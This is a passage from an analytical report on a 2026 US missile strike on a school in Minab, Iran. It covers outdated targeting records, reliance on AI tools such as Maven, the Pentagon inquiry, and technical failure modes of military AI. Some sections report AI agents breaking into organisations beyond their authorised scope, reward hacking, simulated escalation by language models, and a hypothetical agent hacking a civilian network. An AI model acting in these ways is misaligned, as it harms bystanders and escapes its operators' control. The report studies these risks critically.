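The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is responsible for the database, known as MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to enter updates by hand. The GAO said in 2020 that MIDB could not meet current needs. A more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026, MIDB is still the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists, which name protected sites such as schools and hospitals. One outdated entry could therefore leave a building that should be protected available as a target and missing from the no-strike list. Updating such records is slow. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the intelligence agencies needed more than a year to update the critical information on targets there.

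It is less clear what the entry for the school said. Most accounts describe the building as part of a naval facility. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted one person who said it was on record as a factory and was an approved target, and another who knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area. A third described "some confusion" over why the building was on the list. The three descriptions are wrong in the same way, so the error probably has the same cause whichever one the entry used.

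Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'* relays a July 2026 CNN report based on three unnamed sources. They said the platform staff use to develop targets had displayed warnings that intelligence on Iranian sites was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". LiFO adds that a flagged site could join the strike list only with a senior officer's approval. Senior commanders approved such sites anyway, and two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason. Several outlets repeated this story, but they all rely on the same three sources.

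*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports CNN's explanation for why the entry was still out of date. Analysts could not update every record before the war, so they started with mobile and more threatening targets and left fixed sites for later. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. If so, the warnings must have appeared on many targets, and officers could not tell from a warning about a record's age which of the old sites was now a school. That makes the commanders' decision easier to understand, though it hardly justifies attacking a building that nobody had rechecked.

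Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets, according to the Indian newspaper Hindustan Times. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Staff had prepared many of them in advance, so this rate doesn't show how quickly anyone reviewed them. The same officials mentioned cuts in civilian-protection staff.

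Target vetting, in which officials look at new imagery and any disagreement about what a site is, could also have caught the mistake. The doctrine makes vetting optional, though a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the first day of a war. US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, did vet targets beforehand, according to the Los Angeles Times. Either the school's record did not go through vetting or the people who vetted it missed the error.

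### The strike and the death toll

On Saturday 28 February 2026, a school day in Iran, bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. Staff at the school decided to send the children home and telephoned their parents, according to an Associated Press reconstruction. State media announced the closure of all schools at 10:15. Many children were still waiting for their parents when the first missile hit. A teacher who survived put the time at about 11:16 and said a second missile followed within a minute (Airwars, 2026).

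Officials also told Bloomberg about two Tomahawks, a type of American cruise missile. An Iranian education official counted three strikes, but AP could not verify the number. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that Iran's state broadcaster published photographs of fragments that looked like parts of a Tomahawk, though CNN could not confirm where they came from.

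The missiles that hit the school apparently struck the building that planners had chosen, and the mistake was in choosing it. The New York Times (2026) concluded from satellite images and videos that a precision strike hit the school at around the same time as the attacks on the base, and nothing suggests that the missiles went astray.

Counting the dead was difficult. Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out, and many bodies were hard to identify.

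| Who gave the figure | Killed in total | Children killed |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, October 2026 | at least 157 | at least 123 |
| The Minab prosecutor in April, cited by Airwars | 156 | 120 students |
| Amnesty International, cited by Straight Arrow News | 156 | 120 |
| Iranian state media, cited by AP | 168 | not stated |
| Iranian state media, cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer | at least 175 | "many" |
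| Iranian state media, cited by Aydogan | 182 | 168 |
| Iran's ambassador in Geneva, cited by Reuters | not stated | 150 students |
| Los Angeles Times, June 2026 | nearly 200 | about 120 |

Airwars has the best-supported figure because its researchers identified by name every person in their minimum count. They put the upper limit at 168. The prosecutor's total, which includes an unborn child, is one lower than the Airwars minimum. He presented it as a correction of an earlier toll of 168 dead, so reports of 168 children plus 14 adults may have mistaken that earlier toll for the number of children.

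### Accounts of AI's role at Minab

The Pentagon used Maven in this war. Senior officials said it relied on the system to identify the most important targets in Iran and to help choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The New York Times reported that Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, though it did not directly create targets. These statements describe the campaign in general and do not establish what either system did with the school's record. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA.

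The first accounts played down AI's role. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a common kind of human mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) describes Semafor's sources as former military officials and others familiar with the operation.

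Bloomberg published a different account in September. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told it that some Centcom personnel had relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

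These accounts are mostly compatible. If staff wrongly assumed that software was checking the records, then the mistake was both a human error, as Semafor's sources say, and a case of over-reliance on AI, as Bloomberg's sources say. Palantir's statement is also consistent with this, because people can rely on a function that a program never had. After the attack, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies, which suggests that Maven had not been doing this adequately before, or perhaps at all. It remains unclear why staff believed otherwise, including whether their training or the software's display encouraged that belief.

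If Bloomberg's sources are right, staff involved in the Minab strike took the absence of an alarm as a sign that the intelligence was sound. This would be a less familiar form of automation bias than the one in the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18, in which the operator accepted a false alarm.

CNN's account is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's. If the targeting platform warned that records were old and senior commanders overrode the warnings, it is odd to say that staff were waiting for software to warn them. Both accounts can be true if different people were involved, with planners counting on Maven to find errors and commanders overriding the warnings that did appear. Both can also be true if the warnings concerned only the age of a record, while staff expected Maven to detect that the record conflicted with newer evidence. But if the officers who approved the school as a target had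 seen a clear warning about it, over-reliance on Maven would explain much less. CNN's sources do not appear to have said whether the platform that gave the warnings was Maven or a separate program.

The claim that AI had no part in the strike contradicts the claim that reliance on AI contributed to it. Bloomberg's September report deserves more weight here because its sources took part in the inquiry, whereas The New York Times and Semafor published in March, before the investigating general had submitted his report. However, Bloomberg's sources are unnamed, and officials who share the blame might benefit from attributing some of it to software.

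Nobody has established publicly whether Maven proposed the school as a target. It may have retrieved the old entry and ranked it, or planners may have taken the entry from the database themselves and used Maven only to manage the list. The answer would affect how large a part AI played, but probably not the basic cause. The false record was years old and several people had already reviewed the building without correcting it, so a planner working without AI could easily have proposed the same site. On present evidence, AI's most likely contribution was that some staff skipped a check, or did it less carefully, because they thought Maven was doing it for them. The strike was an AI mishap if they would otherwise have found the school, but AI made little difference if they were too rushed to look anyway.

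### The Pentagon's inquiry

After a strike, American forces normally carry out a battle damage assessment in three stages. The first two deal with basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit its intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission.

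*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) cites three sources who said that the military finished the first two stages within a week, and that these indicated the US was responsible. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage, and the sources said this was unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

A US official told Cohen that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because the case needed a body with no connection to agencies that had a role in the strike. The argument has some merit, because the DIA is responsible for the database that held the faulty record. But the DIA had already taken part in the initial review, and one of the sources said DIA analysts could have worked alongside the investigation and given it evidence.

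The sources suspected another motive. About a year earlier, a third-stage DIA assessment had contradicted the president's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost his job. Officials would therefore have had a reason to avoid another such assessment, but no document or named witness confirms that this was their motive.

Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported in March that a separate, formal investigation had opened. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Centcom, ordered it and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, and the general submitted his report in April.

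The report then went to Centcom, the command that had carried out the strike, and stayed there. The official who spoke to Cohen said it was delayed because the failures went back years, involved several layers of possible mistakes, and needed further examination. Cohen's sources said that Centcom had restricted the interviews to a handful of officers, even though commanders who were still attacking Iran could have used the information to avoid similar errors. The restriction was a serious problem because other targets came from the same database.

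In June Defense Secretary Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right", according to AP. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that by October his advisers had told some Pentagon personnel they intended to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. Other officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months, though the Pentagon still described it as ongoing and had made no final decision on when to release the report.

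Press reports up to early December 2026 do not show that the Pentagon has released its findings on the Minab strike, although the midterms took place on 3 November. By contrast, in 2021 the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul and to give details of the operation. A UN-backed mission has already found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime.

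## How could the AI system itself fail?

The school at Minab became a target because people had not updated a record. An AI system can also cause an error on its own, even when its data are current and its operators use it as instructed.

### Distribution shift

Developers train an image classifier on thousands of labelled pictures, adjusting it until it reproduces the labels, but this process doesn't specify which part of a picture matters. If most of the tanks in the training pictures are on sand and most of the lorries are on tarmac, the classifier can score well by distinguishing sand from tarmac. A classifier that does this will make mistakes in a country where tanks use the roads. Engineers call this problem distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained or tested and those in which it is used. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance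 of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the civilian example of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layout are different.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to recognize 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The network identified the vehicle type correctly 96.8 percent of the time on other images from those scenes, but 22.8 percent of the time on images from a factory, a city and a wood. Random guessing would be right 2.5 percent of the time.

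To find out why, Shaya blanked out the vehicles and trained the network on the background alone. It still labeled 75.6 percent of the vehicles correctly in the familiar scenes, but only 6.9 percent in the new ones. Training on the vehicle alone, with the background blanked out, raised accuracy in the new scenes from 22.8 to 30.8 percent. The background had therefore reduced accuracy there, but it explains only a small part of the fall, because more than two-thirds of the labels were still wrong without it.

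Accuracy also depended on the angle of view. It averaged 57 percent when the radar looked down at an angle 15 degrees from the nearest one in training, and 26 percent when the gap was 45 degrees. At the 45-degree gap, Shaya also tried adding training images from the test angle for most vehicle types but not for a few. Accuracy on those few fell from 22.4 to 9.0 percent, because the network classified most of their images as the types with training images from that angle. A system trained on many images of enemy armour and few of civilian lorries could have the same weakness, and would then tend to misidentify lorries as armour. This is an inference from one researcher's work with civilian vehicles and public software, and armed forces may have better data.

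Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a 2021 American test that is closer to military use. An experimental program recognised targets well in perfect conditions but badly after a subtle change. It was right about 25 percent of the time, but its confidence score was 90 percent. Air Force Times quotes Major General Daniel Simpson as saying, "It was confidently wrong." This false confidence is dangerous because a commander might try to prevent errors by ignoring any match that scores below, say, 80 percent, and in this test that rule would have let many of the errors through.

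Developers who lack military pictures may start with civilian ones. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested publicly available detectors on military scenes. To score models trained on civilian data, the researchers merged cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into a single "vehicle" class. This grouping is reasonable for research, but a high score on such a test would not show that a detector can tell a bus from a tank.

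### False alarms when targets are rare

A detector can perform exactly as its developers measured and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 10,000 objects, 100 of them targets. A detector that finds 95 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else would raise 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones.

True alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95

False alarms: 9,900 × 0.02 = 198

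Share of alarms that are right: 95 ÷ (95 + 198) ≈ 32 percent

The detector has classified 98 percent of all the objects correctly, but only about a third of its alarms are right. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the 98 percent figure, although a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99 percent of the objects correctly.

The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common targets are, as the same detector shows in different surroundings:

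| Targets among 10,000 objects | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 200 | 5% |

If half the objects on a test range are targets, testers will see the result in the top row. In war, the crew may face the conditions in the bottom row. Patriot crews did in Iraq in 2003, when there were more than 4,000 aircraft flights for every missile attack. Statisticians call this a label shift, which means that the proportions of targets and other objects change while each kind of object looks the same as before. A successful campaign can also cause a label shift. If an air force destroys 90 of the 100 targets and keeps searching the same area, the share of correct alarms falls from about 32 percent to about 5 percent, even though the software hasn't changed.

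Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the score an object needs before the detector flags it, but the detector will then miss more targets. To make nine in ten alarms correct while still finding 95 targets, they would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent. A second sensor may work better. If it had the same error rates and checked all 293 alarms, it would confirm about 90 of the targets and only four of the false alarms. But this works only if the two sensors' errors are independent, and a hot lorry engine that looks like a launcher on one infrared camera will probably look like one on another.

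Another option is to wait before firing. Larry Lewis, whose 2019 study Brookings cites, recommends letting an uncrewed vehicle hold its fire or move closer to check a suspected threat, at the risk of losing the vehicle. An air-defence crew with a minute to protect itself can't do that. Air Force Times reports that Ukrainian drone companies told Military Times they always leave the final decision to strike to a human operator. In the example above, the operator would have to reject two of every three alarms, which automation bias makes harder.

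### Deception by an enemy

An enemy can cause these errors on purpose. If it captures a drone, its engineers may be able to run the software on altered pictures of their own vehicles to find out which features affect the label. They can then copy those features onto a decoy or cover them up on a real vehicle. They can also send false signals to the sensor.

A decoy endangers civilians when it is placed near them. A dummy rocket launcher in a farmyard may draw a missile that kills the farmer. Disguise can harm civilians less directly. If an army hides its launchers under the canvas of ordinary lorries, its opponent may adjust the software to flag lorries, which would put civilian drivers at risk.

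Experiments suggest that parking a vehicle on different ground could be enough to confuse a classifier trained on radar images, though the enemy would not control which wrong label it gave. Modern networks score about 99 percent on a standard set of radar images of ten military vehicles. When Shaya blanked out all but a narrow frame of background in each picture, a network still identified 73.3 percent of the vehicles. In earlier work that Shaya cites, accuracy on these images fell to between 50 and 60 percent when researchers swapped the background in the test pictures.

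A more precise method is an adversarial perturbation, a small change that is often hard for a person to notice and that someone has calculated to make a model give the wrong label. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists resistance to such changes, and to jamming, among the requirements for radar recognition, but the requirement alone doesn't show how often enemies succeed. Adversarial perturbations are harder to use in the field than in a laboratory, because a pattern that works from one angle may fail from another.

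Deception also makes measured error rates less useful. A 2 percent false-alarm rate is an average over whatever objects the testers used. An enemy who finds one decoy that works will build more like it, and the detector may misidentify nearly all of them.

### An objective that leaves something out

Developers train some programs by giving them a score for good results, and the program learns whatever behaviour raises the score. If the score leaves out something the developers care about, training doesn't teach the program to protect it. This can lead to reward hacking, also known as specification gaming, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines as an agent finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Sometimes the score is wrong, and developers have to change what they reward. In other cases the score is reasonable, but the simulator used for training has a gap or a bug that they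 have to fix.

Leaving a safety rule out of a simulation can affect behaviour, as a simulated dogfight in 2020 shows. In the contest, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, an AI program beat a human fighter pilot. Pilots in real training must stay at least 500 feet apart, but Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that the simulation omitted this rule and that both aircraft routinely broke it. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* describes aircraft coming within 100 feet of a collision. It explains that distance also matters in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly into the debris.

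The human pilot also broke the limit, so the contest exposed a gap in the simulation more than a problem specific to AI. But he knew the real rule and could follow it in a real jet, while a program trained without the rule would have to learn it. The developers of later AI systems for real aircraft recognized this problem. Safety was the prime consideration in their first dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

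Planning software can also leave out relevant factors. In summer 2025, the US Air Force ran an exercise called DASH-2, in which six industry teams and one Air Force team built tools to match aircraft and weapons to targets. The software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, for example, Major General Robert Claude described a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud.

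Such a weapon might lose its target and hit something else. An officer could miss the mistake, because the weapon would be a sensible choice on a clear day. Checking each plan also uses up the time the software saves. Claude blamed the two-week deadline for the software's missing checks and expected later versions to include them. The Air Force said that in an earlier exercise in the series, the software was about seven times as fast as people and made no more mistakes.

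More dramatic examples are usually invented. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical weapon that is given the task of reducing the sound of gunfire and attacks building sites and fireworks because they are loud. Testers would probably catch an objective this crude, but an omission, such as leaving out the weather, is easier to overlook. In 2023 many people shared a story about an AI drone that killed its own operator in an Air Force simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that the colonel who told the story later said he had misspoken and that it was a thought experiment the Air Force had never run.

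### Agents that invent facts or exceed their task

A language model produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, and a likely sentence can be false. Suppose a planning agent has to summarise what is known about a building, and nobody has recently reported on who uses it. Because most such summaries mention recent surveillance, the agent writes that images from last month show soldiers at the gate. It then reads its own summary, treats the soldiers as evidence and moves the building up the target list. An officer who sees only the finished list cannot tell this claim from a real report.

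There is little public evidence of how often this happens in military planning. The War Zone's headline mentions hallucinations, which usually means invented facts, but the error Claude described was an omission. The Air Force tools may not have been language models.

An agent can also do more than its operators authorised. If the permitted route to its goal fails, it may use its tools to try another. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a related problem in deployed models, which sometimes exploit flaws in how a user has specified a task. A military agent ordered to map an enemy's air-defence network might break into a civilian telephone company that shares cables with the network. If the intrusion cut off emergency calls, people could die even though the agent had never resisted its operators.

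In 2026, AI companies reported cases of their systems acting outside their authorised scope. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during another evaluation the same month. In September, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

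The Anthropic and OpenAI break-ins show that capable agents sometimes act outside their assigned task. They happened during cyber tests, so we can't use them to estimate how often an agent that plans air strikes would fail.

Some failures are rare and sudden. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models made decisions for imaginary countries in a crisis. All five tended to escalate at first. They chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most occasionally took violent or nuclear action, and some escalations were hard to predict. Companies have since replaced those models, but a tester who had watched only a few runs could easily have missed the worst behaviour.

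### Why tests miss rare failures

Suppose a weapon completes 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, it would have a 99 percent chance of passing each trial, and its chance of passing all of them would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

or about 5 percent. At any higher failure rate, a clean record would be even less likely. Testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 1 percent, which still allows up to ten failures in 1,000 uses on average.

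As a rule of thumb, if a system passes every trial, the upper limit on its failure rate is three divided by the number of trials. Showing that a weapon fails less than once in 10,000 uses would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, far more than an armed force could afford with live missiles. Small tests can miss even fairly common failures. If an agent exceeded its task in 6 percent of runs, someone who ran it ten times would have about an even chance of never seeing it happen.

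The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble war. Three hundred flights past the same dozen trucks on one desert range provide little evidence of how a system would perform in a city. If Shaya had tested the network only on sandstone and bare soil, a million more images would have confirmed an accuracy of about 97 percent, but the network would still have failed in the factory and the city. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher quoted by Brookings, argues that battlefields will always vary more than the limited data developers use to build and check a system.

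Simulation makes it practical to run many trials, but a simulator can leave out the condition that matters, as DARPA's did. Testers can also search for failures deliberately by changing the ground, the angle and the weather, or by asking a team to play the enemy. This finds faults better than repeating ordinary flights, though it doesn't produce a failure rate, because the testers choose hard cases.

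### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

The Pentagon's independent Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational testing, which examines whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals that included malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam, according to an August letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that cut the office's staff by about 74 percent and its budget by almost 80 percent. In his memo, he promised savings of more than $300 million a year.

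The letter cites GAO for a fall in the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. But the posts in a table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 before the cut, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, so the office has regained some of its staff. The number of weapons programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that some of the programmes removed had ended or merged with others, so not every removal left a weapon without oversight.

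The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or ones outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Breaking Defense lists electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing, as one of the gaps. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. They worried that the services could avoid some tests by using a faster procurement route called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects on that route, according to Warren's letter. New AI weapons could also escape the office's oversight if the services buy them that way.

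GAO's findings are about the office's capacity, and in its published summary GAO does not identify any weapon that reached troops with a fault because of the cuts. The services still run their own tests. But fewer people outside the services can now challenge an unrealistic test. Responsible Statecraft reports that the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by another two-thirds for fiscal year 2027.

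The public can also see less of the results. By 31 July 2026 the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website, and readers now need a Defense Department access card, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to compile the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That is plausible, but some of the material had been public for years, so adversaries could already have copies. POGO, a government watchdog, found on 17 August that the files were still on the site, although no longer linked, and published copies.

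The change therefore matters most for future reports. The law still requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version. If that version isn't posted on the public website, outsiders will find it harder to learn after an accident whether testers already knew about the fault, as they did before the Patriot shot down the Tornado.

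## How could people and several systems fail together?

If testers miss a fault, the people who review the system's output may still catch it before anyone dies. That review failed in 2003, when a Patriot operator approved a recommendation to fire without checking it and an American pilot died. Researchers have only recently begun to test how often soldiers defer to a machine in this way.

### Experiments on automation bias

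In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds they completed ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds a supposed teammate then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described this teammate as either an AI program or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

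Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that it was 20 percent among people with the least, peaked at 25 percent among those with a little more, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding.

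These rates do not measure automation bias directly, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. Participants also had good reason to want help, since on average they identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) came closer to measuring the bias. In 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. They looked at the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture. After they adjusted for differences between the groups, members of the public switched to the AI's answer about 18 percent of the time when it was wrong, and cadets about 8 percent. The adjustment accounted for the cadets' greater skill at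 the task (they got 77 percent of practice aircraft right, against 52 percent for the public). The cadets' training may explain the remaining gap, though the study could not isolate its effect.

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross found the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it. They built a close copy of a real military targeting program and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the program, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.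 The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, and he warns against reading too much into one study. Participants trusted the program less than they trusted human colleagues, but they might still have missed its mistakes, since an officer could approve too many bad proposals from software and even more from analysts.

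*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an Australian experiment that showed 81 trainee officers short films of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and asked them whether to shoot. Some films had labels like those an object-recognition program would add, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on the trainees' decisions. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels altogether. With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

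People deferred far more in the simulated drone strikes studied in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and Clingo, 2024). The AI's advice was random, but participants changed their minds about two-thirds of the time when it disagreed with them, according to a summary by the University of California, Merced. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent on their first choices to about 50 percent on their final ones.

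The most likely reason the results differ is that only some participants could check the advice. The Australian trainees could see the stranger, and the cadets had a guide to compare with the picture. Holbrook's participants were much less certain, and nobody told them whether they had been right. An officer reviewing a target hundreds of miles away may have little information beyond what the software displays, a situation closer to Holbrook's experiment.

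The low rate among the West Point cadets may not hold in service. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, but an officer using targeting software often sees its proposal first. The AI in the test was also wrong about half the time, and armed forces are unlikely to field a program that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when the help was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a system may therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

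The aircraft test also leaves out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. If Bloomberg's unnamed sources are right about reliance on Maven before the Minab strike, that was an error of omission.

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at two American war colleges in 2023 and found that their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on its purpose, its precision, and the degree of human control and outside oversight. He takes this as evidence against the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. But the survey measured attitudes, and a tired officer with sensible attitudes can still accept a bad recommendation.

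### How much a human check adds

Suppose software is wrong about 5 percent of the targets it proposes, and the officer who reviews them also makes a mistake 5 percent of the time. These numbers are invented for illustration. If the two kinds of error are independent, both go wrong on the same target in

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25 percent of cases. Now suppose the officer tends to trust the software and accepts 80 percent of its errors. The share of bad targets that pass is then

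0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04

or 4 percent. In a list of 1,000 proposed targets, 50 would be wrong before the review. An independent reviewer would let two or three of them through, and the trusting reviewer would let through 40.

A reviewer can also repeat the software's error without trusting the software. If an officer checks a proposed target against the same outdated database entry that the software used, the officer will reach the same result. Adding more officers will not help much if they consult the same entry.

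Time matters too. If 20 reviewers work 12 hours each on a list of 1,000 targets, they have

20 × 12 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 14.4 minutes

for each target, without breaks. This is also an illustration. A quarter of an hour may be enough to confirm that a missile launcher is still in a field, but finding out who now uses a building could take much longer. If each target needed an hour, the same team would take more than four days, and if two people had to check every target separately, each would have 7.2 minutes.

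A team of 20 is plausible. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an American army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Two thousand people working the same hours would have had 24 hours of labour for each target. This comparison exaggerates the loss of review time, because many of the 2,000 were support staff who would never have reviewed a target, and staff can prepare targets long before a war. Still, some of the people whose work the software replaced might have noticed a mistake.

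Sources agree less about how fast reviewers have worked in practice. Early reports on Lavender, an Israeli program that helps identify suspected fighters in Gaza, described operators approving targets within seconds. Kahn and colleagues, citing the Washington Post, think those reports were probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the danger came more from the commanders' rule about how much doubt to accept than from operators rushing.

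A faster pace can raise the number of mishaps even if the software is more accurate than people. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day, or 18,250 in a year. He worries that armed forces will attack many more lawful targets because they can, but finding more targets can also mean making more mistakes. If people were wrong about 4 percent of their targets and the AI were wrong about 1 percent, the human process would produce four mistaken targets a year and the AI about 180.

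Supporters of military AI can fairly point out that software also catches mistakes that tired people miss. A program can compare every site on a list with recent images as thoroughly at night as during the day. If people choose the targets and software checks them, and their errors are independent, the 0.25 percent calculation supports using the software. Such a check might well have flagged the school at Minab.

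Such a check helps only if people act on it. In one set of films in the Australian experiment, trainees were much more likely to make the wrong decision when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. In the camera case, the wrong decision was to shoot someone who posed no threat. Correct labels did not significantly improve their decisions. Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and members of the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice.

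That 45 percent probably exaggerates people's distrust. The AI was right in about half the trials, so 45 percent of all trials would be about nine in ten of those in which it was right. The published counts suggest that the researchers included people who had no reason to change their answer because the AI agreed with it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have been confident in their first answer.

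It is probably best for a person and a program to judge the target separately, using different evidence where possible, before the person making the final decision sees either result. But this takes longer than approving a list, and armed forces often buy the software to save time. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

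### When one fault affects a whole fleet

Two copies of a program that receive the same data will normally make the same mistake, whereas two tired officers will usually make different ones. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes many systems fail in the same way. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, presents this risk as one of its main arguments against removing people from decisions to attack.

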